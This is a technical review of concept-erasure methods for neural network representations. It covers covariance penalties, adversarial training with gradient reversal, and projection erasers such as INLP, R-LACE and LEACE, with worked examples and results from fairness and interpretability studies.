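If λ is too large, the network may not train at all. *Utilizing Class Information for Deep Network Representation Shaping* (2018) reports this failure for a related penalty on the covariances between units within each class. Published weights are a poor guide to choosing λ because they depend on the scale of each loss. Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, used a weight of 10 for handwritten digits and 1,000 for faces.

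### Separating a label from everything else

Cheung and colleagues wanted to separate an image's label from its other properties. They trained autoencoders, which compress an input into a code and reconstruct the input from it. One part of the code predicts the label, such as a facial expression. The other part, the latent units, holds whatever else the reconstruction needs, such as the person's identity. If ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of label i and uⱼ is latent unit j, their cross-covariance penalty is

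½ × the sum over all i and j of Cov(ŷᵢ, uⱼ)².

When the penalty is zero, no weighted sum of the latent units covaries with the predicted labels. Cheung and colleagues applied the penalty to a network trained on face images, with 793 latent units and seven expressions. Without it, information about the expression spread across hundreds of latent units, and changing the expression label didn't change the reconstructed face. With it, changing the label changed the expression and left other facial features largely intact. They judged this by looking at the images and didn't report results from a refitted probe. The decoder also received the label separately, so training put little pressure on the network to encode the expression nonlinearly.

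Unlike P, this penalty uses covariances without dividing by the standard deviations. Multiplying every latent unit by 0.1 therefore lowers the penalty by a factor of 100, and the decoder can compensate with weights ten times larger. Because of batch noise, even a unit that is independent of the label has a nonzero expected squared covariance with it, proportional to the unit's variance. Training can therefore also lower the penalty by shrinking units that contain no information about the label.

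Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, use the cross-covariance penalty in a model that predicts how a cell's gene activity would change under an intervention such as a drug treatment. The model changes the "treated" concept, keeps the cell's other factors fixed and decodes the result. If those other factors still encoded the treatment, the edit would be incomplete. Andersson and colleagues recognise that the model could lower the penalty by shrinking the other factors towards zero, and they rely on ReLU units to prevent this. A ReLU alone can't, because multiplying its input by 0.1 also multiplies its output by 0.1. Their proof that the penalty separates the concepts from the other factors uses a linear approximation of the network around the average input, so it shows only that small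 changes in the two are uncorrelated, and a nonlinear dependence can remain.

### Constraining the output or the features

In fairness research, *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) applies a covariance constraint only to the classifier's decision. It measures each person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, and requires the covariance between that distance and a sensitive attribute such as gender to stay between −c and c, for a chosen threshold c. For a linear classifier, this constrains only the direction of the weight vector, so the features can still reveal gender along any other direction. The paper uses covariance because it keeps the training problem convex for classifiers such as logistic regression, whereas directly constraining the two groups' acceptance rates would not.

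The covariance is only a rough proxy for those rates. In the earlier example with a 75% accurate threshold, the covariance is zero but the acceptance rates are 75% and 25%. Zafar and colleagues use the "80% rule" as their fairness standard, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. Here it is only a third. They also state that equal acceptance rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large sample, but this isn't true in general. Suppose half of one group is at +3 and half at −1, while half of the other is at +1 and half at −1. The acceptance rates are equal, but the mean distances are 1 and 0, so the covariance isn't zero.

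Constraining the features can protect models that other people later train on them. *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (2025) makes this argument for a method that removes sensitive information while projecting data onto a linear subspace. The argument holds only if the features are independent of the sensitive attribute, which zero covariance does not guarantee.

Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, aim for something closer to independence. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict a protected variable such as age from the features. The adversary maximises the squared correlation between its prediction and the true value, while the feature extractor minimises it. Adeli and colleagues prefer squared correlation to squared error because it stays between 0 and 1, whereas the feature extractor could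 increase the adversary's squared error without limit by shifting the predictions away from the true values, which removes no information about age.

If the adversary could only compute weighted sums, its best squared correlation would be R², so this loss would be equivalent to the whitened penalty. The adversary also learns over many batches, which avoids the problem of fitting a new probe to 64 examples. Adeli and colleagues use a nonlinear adversary with one hidden layer. They prove that if every function of the features has zero covariance with the protected variable, the variable's average is the same whatever the features are. For a concept with two classes, this is full independence, so fully meeting the objective would erase the concept, including any nonlinear code for it. The proof requires zero covariance for all functions, but a real adversary searches only those that its architecture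 and training can reach.

Adeli and colleagues' experiment on diagnosing HIV from brain scans shows the difference between constraining a network's output and constraining its features. The patients were older on average than the healthy controls, so a network could use signs of age as a shortcut. Adeli and colleagues measured the dependence between features and age with the squared distance correlation, which is zero only when the two are independent. It was 0.21 for an ordinary network and 0.15 for one trained with an adaptation of Zafar and colleagues' method, which penalised the correlation between age and the network's output. The adversarial loss on the features lowered it to 0.05, with slightly better diagnostic accuracy than the output penalty (74.2% against 73.2%, averaged over patients and controls).

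Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) tested the same approach in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*. After training, they replaced the adversary with a new one, trained from scratch on the final features, and used it to predict the ages of healthy people whose scans were not in its training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with true age, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.95 when the features came from an ordinary network. The new probe had the same architecture as the old adversary, so a different kind of probe might have predicted age better.

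Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty only to the healthy controls. HIV speeds up brain ageing, so removing every association with age across the whole group would also remove signs of the disease. Ignoring a similar link lowered accuracy in a second experiment, which predicted the sex of adolescents from brain scans. Girls in the sample were further into puberty than boys. On a subset matched for pubertal stage, the network was 83.3% accurate when the penalty applied to everyone and 88.5% accurate when it applied only to boys. An ordinary network was 87.3% accurate.

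Even a penalty that works as intended can remove information that the task needs. Suppose disease risk depends only on brain shrinkage, and half of the variance in shrinkage comes from age and half from individual differences. A network that predicts risk from shrinkage isn't using a shortcut, but removing all correlation with age would still discard half of the useful signal. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this result. They also show that when age can be only partly predicted from a scan, adversarial training generally fails to isolate the half that comes from individual differences.

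Pfeuffer and colleagues recommend including age in the model as a separate term. They tested this on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, by resampling the training data so that age was associated with heavy drinking. On test data without that association, an ordinary network's AUC for predicting heavy drinking fell from about 0.70 to 0.62. Methods that decorrelate the features or predictions from age after training, including LEACE, recovered only a small part of that drop. Refitting the last layer with age as a separate term recovered most of it.

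## What does training against an adversarial probe achieve, and why do new probes often recover the concept?

A developer can train a probe alongside the network as an adversary and reward the network when the probe fails, instead of computing a correlation penalty. Adeli and colleagues did this with brain scans. But even when the adversary's accuracy is at chance, a probe refitted to the same activations can still predict the concept.

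### How gradient reversal works

The standard method comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They had labelled images from one source, such as plain handwritten digits, and wanted a classifier that also worked on unlabelled images from another, such as digits drawn over photographs. The concept to hide was the source of the image. An encoder computes the activation h, a label predictor reads the digit from h, and the adversary reads the source from h. Training adjusts the encoder and the label predictor to minimise

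task loss − λ × the adversary's loss,

and adjusts the adversary to minimise its own loss. This is a minimax objective, because the encoder raises the same loss that the adversary lowers. Each training step has four parts:

1. In the forward pass, the encoder computes h for a batch, and the label predictor and the adversary make their predictions from it.
2. In the backward pass, the adversary's weights take an ordinary gradient step, which improves its predictions.
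3. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to h then reaches a gradient reversal layer between the adversary and the encoder. This layer does nothing in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ.
4. The encoder adds the reversed gradient to the gradient from the task loss and takes a step.

If a linear adversary with weights w gives an example the probability p, the gradient of the log loss with respect to h is (p − z)w. Suppose w is (2, −1) and the adversary gives a positive example (z = 1) a probability of 0.8. The gradient is then (−0.4, 0.2). With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the reversed gradient moves h by (−0.04, 0.02), which lowers the adversary's score by 0.1.

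Ganin and Lempitsky updated all three parts at every step, though a common alternative is to train the adversary for several steps with the encoder frozen, then update the encoder. They raised λ gradually from 0 to 1, because an untrained adversary gives the encoder a noisy signal. Their method increased accuracy on the digits over photographs from 57.5% to 81.5%. They found that adaptation tended to succeed when the adversary's error was high, and suggested using that error to choose settings.

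### What a perfect linear adversary would achieve

Suppose the concept is present in half of the inputs and a linear adversary reaches its lowest possible log loss after every change to the encoder. That loss is at most ln 2, the loss of a constant guess, and it equals ln 2 exactly when the class means are equal. An encoder that maximises this loss therefore linearly guards the concept. Erasing the concept and encoding it as an XOR both achieve this maximum.

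We can also work out how strongly a perfect adversary pushes when the concept is nearly guarded. Write the label as y = ±1. For small scores s, the log loss is approximately

ln 2 − ys/2 + s²/8.

Near guardedness, the lowest average logistic loss a linear probe can reach is about ln 2 − R²/2, where R² is again the share of the label's variance that the best linear probe explains. A perfect linear adversary is therefore equivalent to the whitened penalty at half the weight in this regime, and it leaves a linear residual for the same reason. If the task loss falls by g for each unit of R, training settles at R = g/λ, where λ is the adversary's weight.

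Ganin and Lempitsky note that an adversary's loss measures the difference between the two data sources only if the adversary has been trained to distinguish them optimally. But in practice, the adversary has usually been trained for only a few steps since the encoder last changed.

### An adversary that lags behind

A network with one channel shows what the delay can do. Let h be m for every positive example and −m for every negative one, so the concept is hidden only when m = 0. The encoder controls m, and the adversary's score is wh. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of η, simultaneous gradient steps give

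w ← w + ησm and m ← m − ησw, where σ = 1/(1 + e^(wm)).

If m starts at 1 and w at 0, with η = 1, m doesn't change in the first step because the adversary's weight is still zero. Over the next four steps, m falls to 0.81, 0.52, 0.12 and −0.50. It passes zero, where the concept would be hidden, because w is still about 1.3 when m gets there. With m negative and w positive, the adversary misclassifies every example, but a refitted probe with a negative weight classifies them all correctly because only the sign that means "present" has changed.

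The adversary's weight later turns negative too, and m swings back. Each step multiplies w² + m² by 1 + η²σ², so the two parameters spiral slowly outwards. The adversary's accuracy alternates between 100% and 0%, so its average over training can look close to chance. Noise in the activations or weight decay on the adversary damps this motion, so a real network may settle if the learning rate is low enough.

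The log loss encourages the overshoot because it is 0.693 at chance and higher when the adversary confidently predicts the wrong label, so the encoder can raise the adversary's loss further by going past chance. Adeli and colleagues' squared correlation doesn't have this problem, because for a fixed adversary it penalises the encoder equally for correlations of −0.5 and 0.5.

The reversed gradient can also be weakest when the concept is easiest to read. It contains the factor p − z, whose size is 0.5 when the adversary is at chance but only 0.01 when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which trains language models to resist jailbreaks, suggests this is one reason gradient reversal worked less well there than alternating between training the classifier and training the main network. Ganin and Lempitsky had already tried to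 avoid the weak gradient by having the encoder minimise the adversary's loss on swapped labels, but this made no significant difference in their experiments.

### A refitted probe on the same tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured the gap in accuracy between the adversary and a probe trained afterwards. They trained a recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary, a network with one hidden layer, predicted the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and wording. The task and demographic labels were both balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%. After training, they froze the recurrent network and trained a new probe with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets.

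| Task | Attribute | Refitted probe, no adversary in training | Refitted probe, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary's own accuracy was 49.0%. The refitted probe had the same architecture and data but trained on activations that no longer changed, so the adversary's lag can explain the difference. Elazar and Goldberg also found that probes could recover the attributes even from tweets the encoder had trained on. Probes fitted to 90% of those tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the remaining 10%. On 166,000 new tweets, the probe for race reached 59.7%. They suspect that rare words are partly responsible, because an encoder that seldom sees a word has few chances to remove what it reveals.

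A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned the gender and age results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They kept the original tweet collection but added a test set of tweets by people who were not in the training data. After adversarial training, refitted probes scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on this test set. On other Twitter datasets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, the same probes scored between 48.3% and 52.6%, apart from 55.1% for age on blogs. The researchers concluded that the probes had mostly learned correlations specific to one collection of tweets.

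The probes for the network without an adversary did no better on the other datasets, at 50.3% to 51.6%, so adversarial training does not explain the low scores. Barrett and colleagues also didn't refit the probes on the new datasets. Their result shows that a probe fitted to one collection of tweets transfers badly, but a new probe fitted to labelled blogs might still recover age from the activations for blogs. They did not retest race, and they describe their findings as separate from the 2018 paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute.

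### Does the gap persist in recent work?

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found a similar gap in a network that predicts a mouse's age from its gene activity. They trained it against an adversary that predicted attributes of the sample, such as the dataset it came from. The correlation between the adversary's predictions and the true attributes fell during training, yet a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Stronger adversarial training usually, but not always, lowered the logistic regression's accuracy.

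Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, had more success with a linear adversary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, to summarise hospital stays while hiding the patient's recorded race. The adversary read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Refitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell towards chance on that activation (20%, on balanced data with five groups), and the summaries remained useful. They chose which version of the model to keep by fitting new logistic regressions on separate validation data. This mattered because the trade-off between leakage and summary quality did not improve steadily during training, so the final version was not necessarily the best.

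Race was still much easier to predict from the activations averaged over all the prompt's tokens. The adversary never received that average, so training did not penalise the network for revealing race there. A hospital that stored the average would have gained little from the protection on the last token.

### An adversary weaker than the later probe

Even an adversary that keeps up with the encoder protects only against probes no stronger than itself. On the XOR points, the best linear adversary has weights of zero. The reversed gradient is then also zero, so it doesn't change the encoder, even though a small neural network can decode the concept perfectly from the encoder's output.

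Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) found a related difficulty with attributes that were encoded mainly nonlinearly from the start. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, they trained a network to recognise speakers by voice. Without an adversary, linear probes easily read the speaker's gender, while age and accent were encoded more weakly and were accessible mainly to nonlinear probes. Adversarial training reduced the information about gender but had little effect on age or accent.

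To bound the label predictor's error on the new images, Ganin and Lempitsky assume a strong adversary that can compute the XOR of any two label predictors. A developer who wants to force a concept into a nonlinear code needs a weaker adversary, one that can find every linear trace of the concept but cannot read the nonlinear code.

### Instability and damage to the main task

As with the correlation penalty, too large a λ can stop the network from learning its task. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, a λ of 5 left sentiment accuracy at 50%, which is chance level. Olijslager and colleagues report a clear trade-off between hiding demographic attributes and recognising speakers.

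Some of the damage comes from the optimiser. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analyse the encoder, the label predictor and the adversary as three players in a game, each with its own loss. Ordinary gradient descent always moves downhill on a single loss, but with a reversed gradient there is no single loss to descend. Near an equilibrium the parameters tend to rotate around it, as m and w do above. If a rotating pattern decays at rate r and turns at a faster rate f, Acuna and colleagues' stability condition requires a learning rate below

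2r / (f² − r²).

They illustrate this with three parameters, where the encoder and the adversary react much more strongly to each other than to themselves. There r is 3 and f is about 99, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what its own formula gives.)

Acuna and colleagues propose taking a trial step, recomputing the gradients at the new point, and moving by the average of the old and new gradients. In the one-channel example with η = 1, this cuts the growth of w² + m² near the centre from 25% per step to about 1.6%. On a benchmark that trains on synthetic images and tests on photographs, it raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. When they added it to a stronger method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4% in about a third of the training steps. These scores measure performance on the test images, and a refitted probe might still distinguish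 the two sources.

### Removing the wrong thing

An adversary can also push the encoder to remove information that isn't part of the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely on features that are merely correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly.

In the following example, the sign of h₁ gives the task label and the sign of h₂ gives the concept. The first two rows are the common cases, in which the labels agree.

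| h₁ | h₂ | Task label | Concept | h₁ + h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | + | + | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | − | − | −2 |
| −1 | +3 | − | + | +2 |
| +1 | −3 | + | − | −2 |

A probe that uses only h₂ classifies the concept perfectly, and the closest points are 1 away from its boundary. The probe h₁ + h₂ is also perfect, and every point is 1.41 away from its boundary. When trained long enough on linearly separable data, logistic regression without regularisation approaches the boundary with the widest margin. It therefore learns h₁ + h₂, which gives the task feature as much weight as the concept feature.

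Kumar and colleagues' argument also applies to null-space projection, the erasure method behind amnesic probing, which deletes the direction that a linear probe uses and then repeats this with a new probe. In this example, deleting h₁ + h₂ replaces h₁ with (h₁ − h₂)/2. A task classifier that used only h₁, and so ignored the concept, now gives the four rows scores of 0, 0, −2 and +2. It can no longer classify the common cases, and because its score now depends on h₂, it uses the concept that the edit was meant to remove.

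Kumar and colleagues found the same thing with real text. They took language models fine-tuned on data in which the concept never varied, so the task classifiers had no reason to use it. One task was to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was whether the second contained a negation such as "never". Repeated projection reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were at all associated in the projection data. Stopping early didn't reliably help. On a synthetic task where the concept and task labels agreed 80% of the time, they stopped when task accuracy first dropped. Changing the concept in the input then moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

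A drop in task accuracy after projecting out a concept doesn't prove that the model used the concept, because the projection may also remove correlated information. This weakens the inference behind amnesic probing. Removing coarse parts of speech from BERT, for example, may have hurt word prediction partly by removing correlated information. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out, since removing random directions is unlikely to remove the same information.

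A related problem with adversarial training is that the adversary's accuracy can't show whether the concept's own features are gone. If task and concept agree on 80% of examples, an adversary can be 80% accurate from the task information alone. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a linear layer on fixed features, an encoder that retains concept features can leave the adversary as accurate as one without them, while separating the task labels by a wider margin. Training for a wide margin would then favour the encoder that retains them.

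To test this, they measured accuracy on the examples where the usual association between task and concept doesn't hold, and compared it with a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. By this measure, adversarial training reduced the reliance on negation but left it well above zero. On two Twitter datasets and the synthetic task, it produced no significant reduction. When they started from a classifier that didn't rely on negation, adversarial training made it rely on negation.

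Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found the same weakness in linear probes on two current language models, though without training the models against the probes. One probe predicted whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. In its training data, sentiment about service and sentiment about food agreed 90% of the time. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically tied for the best AUC, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the two service classes. Training on data where the two sentiments were unrelated greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it, because the model's directions for the two sentiments overlapped. Balanced data for the adversary should therefore help, though it may not be enough.

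### How far did stronger adversaries help?

Elazar and Goldberg tried several methods of strengthening the adversary. The table gives the refitted probe's accuracy for the best setting of each method. The race results come from the sentiment task, and the gender and age results come from the mention task.

| Change to the adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
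| More hidden units | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Different λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Several adversaries at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

These are the best results from several attempts, so they overstate how well the remedies work. For age, the largest adversaries made the results worse, and the refitted probe scored about 60%. Five adversaries with different random starting weights worked best for race and gender, but with ten the network did not learn the main task at all. When the sentiment data were unbalanced, with 80% of one sentiment class coming from one racial group, the refitted probe scored 60.6% after training with the standard adversary. Using two adversaries raised this to 70.8%, while using five lowered it to 58.6%.

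Restarting the adversary should in principle reduce the lag, since a new adversary isn't tied to an outdated direction. But Elazar and Goldberg saw no improvement from resetting the adversary's weights every few epochs, or from training it for a while before reversing its gradient. Fel and colleagues report that one of their penalties erased the image background from the activations when they refreshed the probe during training.

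Since none of these changes is reliable, the adversary's score should not count as evidence that the concept is hidden. Elazar and Goldberg recommend a separately trained probe, preferably tested on unseen data. A result far below chance also counts as leakage. One of their refitted probes for gender was right only 42.8% of the time, and reversing its answers would make it right 57.2% of the time. (To know that it should reverse them, an attacker would need some labelled examples from outside the probe's training data.)

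A single refitted probe can miss remaining information about the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore tests its eraser with several kinds of probe, each trained from scratch, and repeats the training with different random starts or settings. After the author's dialect was erased from the activations for tweets, a four-layer neural network predicted it with 52.9% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common dialect. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel reached 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each tweet by the most similar activations in the training data, reached 57.3%.

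## What do projection-based erasers guarantee?

The erasers in this section don't change the network's weights. A researcher collects activations from a trained network, computes a linear map from them, and applies it to every later activation. Because the network can't adapt to the edit, the researcher can calculate a map that makes the class means equal, whereas an adversary has to search for one. LEACE, the best known of these erasers, equalises the means with the smallest average change to the activations that any linear map allows. Its guarantee covers only linear probes, and only activations distributed like its fitting data.

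### Deleting one probe's direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), the method behind amnesic probing. In each round, the researcher trains a linear classifier for the concept, with weights w, and then removes each activation's component along w:

h ← h − (w·h / w·w) w.

The classifier now gives every input the same score. The next round trains a new classifier on the edited activations, and this repeats until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. For a concept with two classes, each round removes one dimension.

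The researchers tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed vectors for individual words, by erasing whether a word lies towards "he" or "she". A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ten rounds reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. The researchers used 300 classifiers to hide gender in BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

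A small example suggests another explanation. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let n be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two channels be

h₁ = n + z and h₂ = n.

This is the two-channel layer from the discussion of correlation penalties, with 0.05 replaced by 1. The best linear probe is h₁ − h₂, which equals z. INLP therefore deletes the direction (1, −1), and both channels become n + z/2. A probe can no longer cancel the noise, but the concept is still present, and a new probe explains 20% of the concept's variance. The second round deletes the direction (1, 1), which leaves nothing. *Shielded Representations* (2023) makes the general point that every INLP step shrinks the activations and enough steps reduce them to zero.

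Only h₁ covaries with z, so deleting h₁ would have hidden the concept in one step. INLP fails to do this because it deletes the direction that best predicts the concept. That direction depends on how the noise cancels, and it is usually not the direction in which the class means differ.

### R-LACE: searching for the right direction

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats erasure as a minimax game like the one in adversarial training, except that the player hiding the concept can only delete k directions from the activations. The other player fits the best linear predictor of the concept. INLP optimises only the predictor, then deletes the directions it used.

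For squared error and a single concept, the game has an exact solution with k = 1. Let c be the vector of covariances between the channels and z, and Σ the channels' covariance matrix. The solution deletes the direction c, which is (1, 0) in the example. INLP's first step deletes the direction Σ⁻¹c, the weight vector of the best linear predictor, which is (1, −1) in the example.

For logistic regression, the researchers found no formula. They also could not rely on ordinary optimisation, because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. For example, averaging "delete h₁" with "delete h₂" halves both channels and deletes neither. Their method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), therefore searches a larger set that includes all such averages. It alternates gradient steps for the predictor and the matrix, and moves the matrix back into the set after each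 step.

On the GloVe vectors, deleting one direction with R-LACE brought a linear classifier close to 50%. INLP had not reached that level after 20 directions. The difference was just as large for BERT's biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time:

| Edit to BERT's activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
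| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

So removing one direction was enough, and most of the directions INLP removed could have been kept. Nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender from the edited GloVe vectors with over 90% accuracy.

For a concept with two classes, the search wasn't needed either. By the equal-means theorem, the right direction to delete is the difference between the class means, because deleting any other single direction leaves the means unequal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this edit under the name Mean Projection. Mean Projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

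On some tests, INLP's extra deletions don't look harmful. They raised the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, and INLP did better than Mean Projection on a test of gender associations. But an experimenter who wants to know what one concept contributes needs an edit that changes little besides that concept.

### The LEACE formula

Deleting h₁ hides z in the example, but a smaller edit does too. If a matrix P edits the activations, their covariance with z changes from c to Pc. As *LEACE* points out, P therefore guards the concept if and only if Pc = 0. P must remove the direction c, but this condition doesn't determine where the remaining information goes.

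In the example, (1, 0) must disappear, so the edited activation can depend only on h₂. Suppose we leave the second channel alone and replace the first with a × h₂, for some number a. The mean squared change is

E[(n + z − an)²] = (1 − a)² + 1.

Deleting h₁ means setting a = 0, at a cost of 2. The best choice is a = 1, which turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₂, h₂) at a cost of 1. This is the LEACE solution. It uses h₂ to reconstruct the part of h₁ that has nothing to do with the concept. (INLP's two rounds cost 3, the total variance of the layer.)

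For any number of classes, with μ as the mean activation, the formula is

r(h) = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ).

The matrix W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the activations, Q projects them onto the directions that covary with the class labels after whitening, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from h. If some directions have no variance, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.

With two classes, the formula has a simpler form. Let ẑ be the best linear prediction of z from h, in the least-squares sense. Then

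r(h) = h − c(ẑ − E[ẑ]) / Var(ẑ).

LEACE regresses each channel on ẑ and keeps the residual. In the example, ẑ = h₁ − h₂, so LEACE subtracts h₁ − h₂ from the first channel and nothing from the second.

This form also shows why no linear map can do the job with a smaller change:

1. The error of a least-squares prediction, z − ẑ, is uncorrelated with every channel. Any weighted sum of the channels therefore has the same covariance with ẑ as with z.
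2. An edited channel is itself a weighted sum of the original channels plus a constant. To be uncorrelated with z, it has to be uncorrelated with ẑ.
3. Among all variables uncorrelated with ẑ, the one closest to a given channel in mean square is the residual from regressing that channel on ẑ.

LEACE makes the smallest possible mean squared change to every channel and along every other direction in activation space. It therefore still minimises the mean squared change when some channels or directions are weighted more heavily than others.

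Earlier erasers used orthogonal projections because an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a chosen plane. LEACE keeps points closer to their original positions by choosing a different plane. In the example, it moves points horizontally onto the line h₁ = h₂, whereas deleting h₁ moves them onto the vertical axis.

Both edits leave exactly the same information, h₂, so a new unregularised linear classifier or an attacker's nonlinear probe could do equally well on either. The smaller edit helps when the later layers are frozen and work best on activations like the originals. On BERT representations of biographies, LEACE reduced accuracy at predicting gender to chance while changing the activations less than INLP or R-LACE did, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

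### What survives in the spread

In the example so far, n has the same distribution whether z is +1 or −1, so (h₂, h₂) contains no information about the concept. Now suppose the variance of n is 1.8 when z = +1 and 0.2 when z = −1. Its mean is still zero in both classes, and its overall variance is still 1.

The covariance between h₂ and z is still zero and Σ is the same, so the LEACE formula still gives (h₂, h₂), with a mean squared change of 1. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. But activations with z = +1 now tend to lie three times as far from the origin as those with z = −1. If n is normally distributed within each class, a probe that computes h₂² has an AUC of 0.80. If n were always 0 for z = −1, the probe would separate the classes perfectly.

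This code was already in h₂ before the LEACE edit, since a fixed function of h can't add information about z. LEACE is designed to remove only the covariance with z, and its formula uses only means and covariances, so it doesn't account for a difference in spread. Other erasers match more of the distribution, but they change the activations more.

### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

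When the concept and the main task are related, LEACE also removes some linear information about the task. If a task label y has a covariance of 0.5 with both n and z, the two channels have covariances of 1 and 0.5 with y. After LEACE, both covariances are 0.5, because the contribution from z has been removed from the first channel.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the requirement that every channel's covariance with the task label stay the same. Its eraser, SPLINCE, is the linear map with the smallest mean squared change that meets both requirements. In the example, SPLINCE must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 0.5) unchanged. The only linear map that does this sends (h₁, h₂) to (2h₂, h₂). The first channel keeps its covariance of 1 with y because SPLINCE doubles the noise n, which also predicts y. The mean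 squared change is 2, twice that of LEACE.

SPLINCE leaves the same information as LEACE here too, so the choice between them matters mainly when the later classifier is frozen or regularised. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE harmed performance on the main task less than other erasers did on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns. No SPLINCE map exists if the concept and the task covary with the activations along the same direction, because removing the concept's covariance would also remove the task's.

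Preserving the task's covariance also leads to the conditional leakage that He and colleagues describe. In the example, n alone carries no information about z. But n and z both contribute to y, so anyone who knows y can use n to guess z better.

### Free-form and oracle LEACE

The two-class formula for LEACE subtracts from h whatever a linear prediction of z explains. Two variants keep the formula and replace ẑ with something closer to z. If g is the replacement, the edit is

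h − c(g − E[g]) / Var(g),

and the mean squared change is |c|² / Var(g). A better prediction of z has a higher variance, so the edit gets smaller.

Free-form LEACE, from EleutherAI, the research group behind the original method, sets g to E[z | h], the best prediction of z from h, linear or not. Suppose a layer has one channel, h = z + 2m, where m is a fair coin flip of +1 or −1. The activation is 3 or −1 when z = +1, and 1 or −3 when z = −1, so h determines z. With only one channel, LEACE has to replace every activation with the mean, 0, which is a mean squared change of 5. Free-form LEACE subtracts z and keeps 2m, for a mean squared change of 1.

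E[z | h] is hard to estimate, and in a large layer estimating it means training a network to predict the concept. The guarantee depends on this estimate, because the formula removes all covariance with z only if the estimate's covariance with z equals the estimate's variance. If the network is overconfident, this condition fails and some covariance with z remains.

Oracle LEACE sets g to z. It needs the true label of every input it edits, but it makes the smallest change of any method that equalises the class means. With balanced classes, it shifts every example towards the other class's mean by half the difference between the two means. EleutherAI warns that this can increase the information that nonlinear probes can read, because the edit depends on the label.

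For example, suppose a single binary channel h is 1 for three quarters of the positives and one quarter of the negatives, and 0 otherwise. The class means are then 0.75 and 0.25, and no probe can be more than 75% accurate.

| | h = 0 becomes | h = 1 becomes | Mean after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept present | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Concept absent | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The means are now equal, but each of the four values occurs in only one class, so a nonlinear probe can still identify the class perfectly. Ordinary LEACE would have replaced every activation with 0.5 and erased the concept completely.

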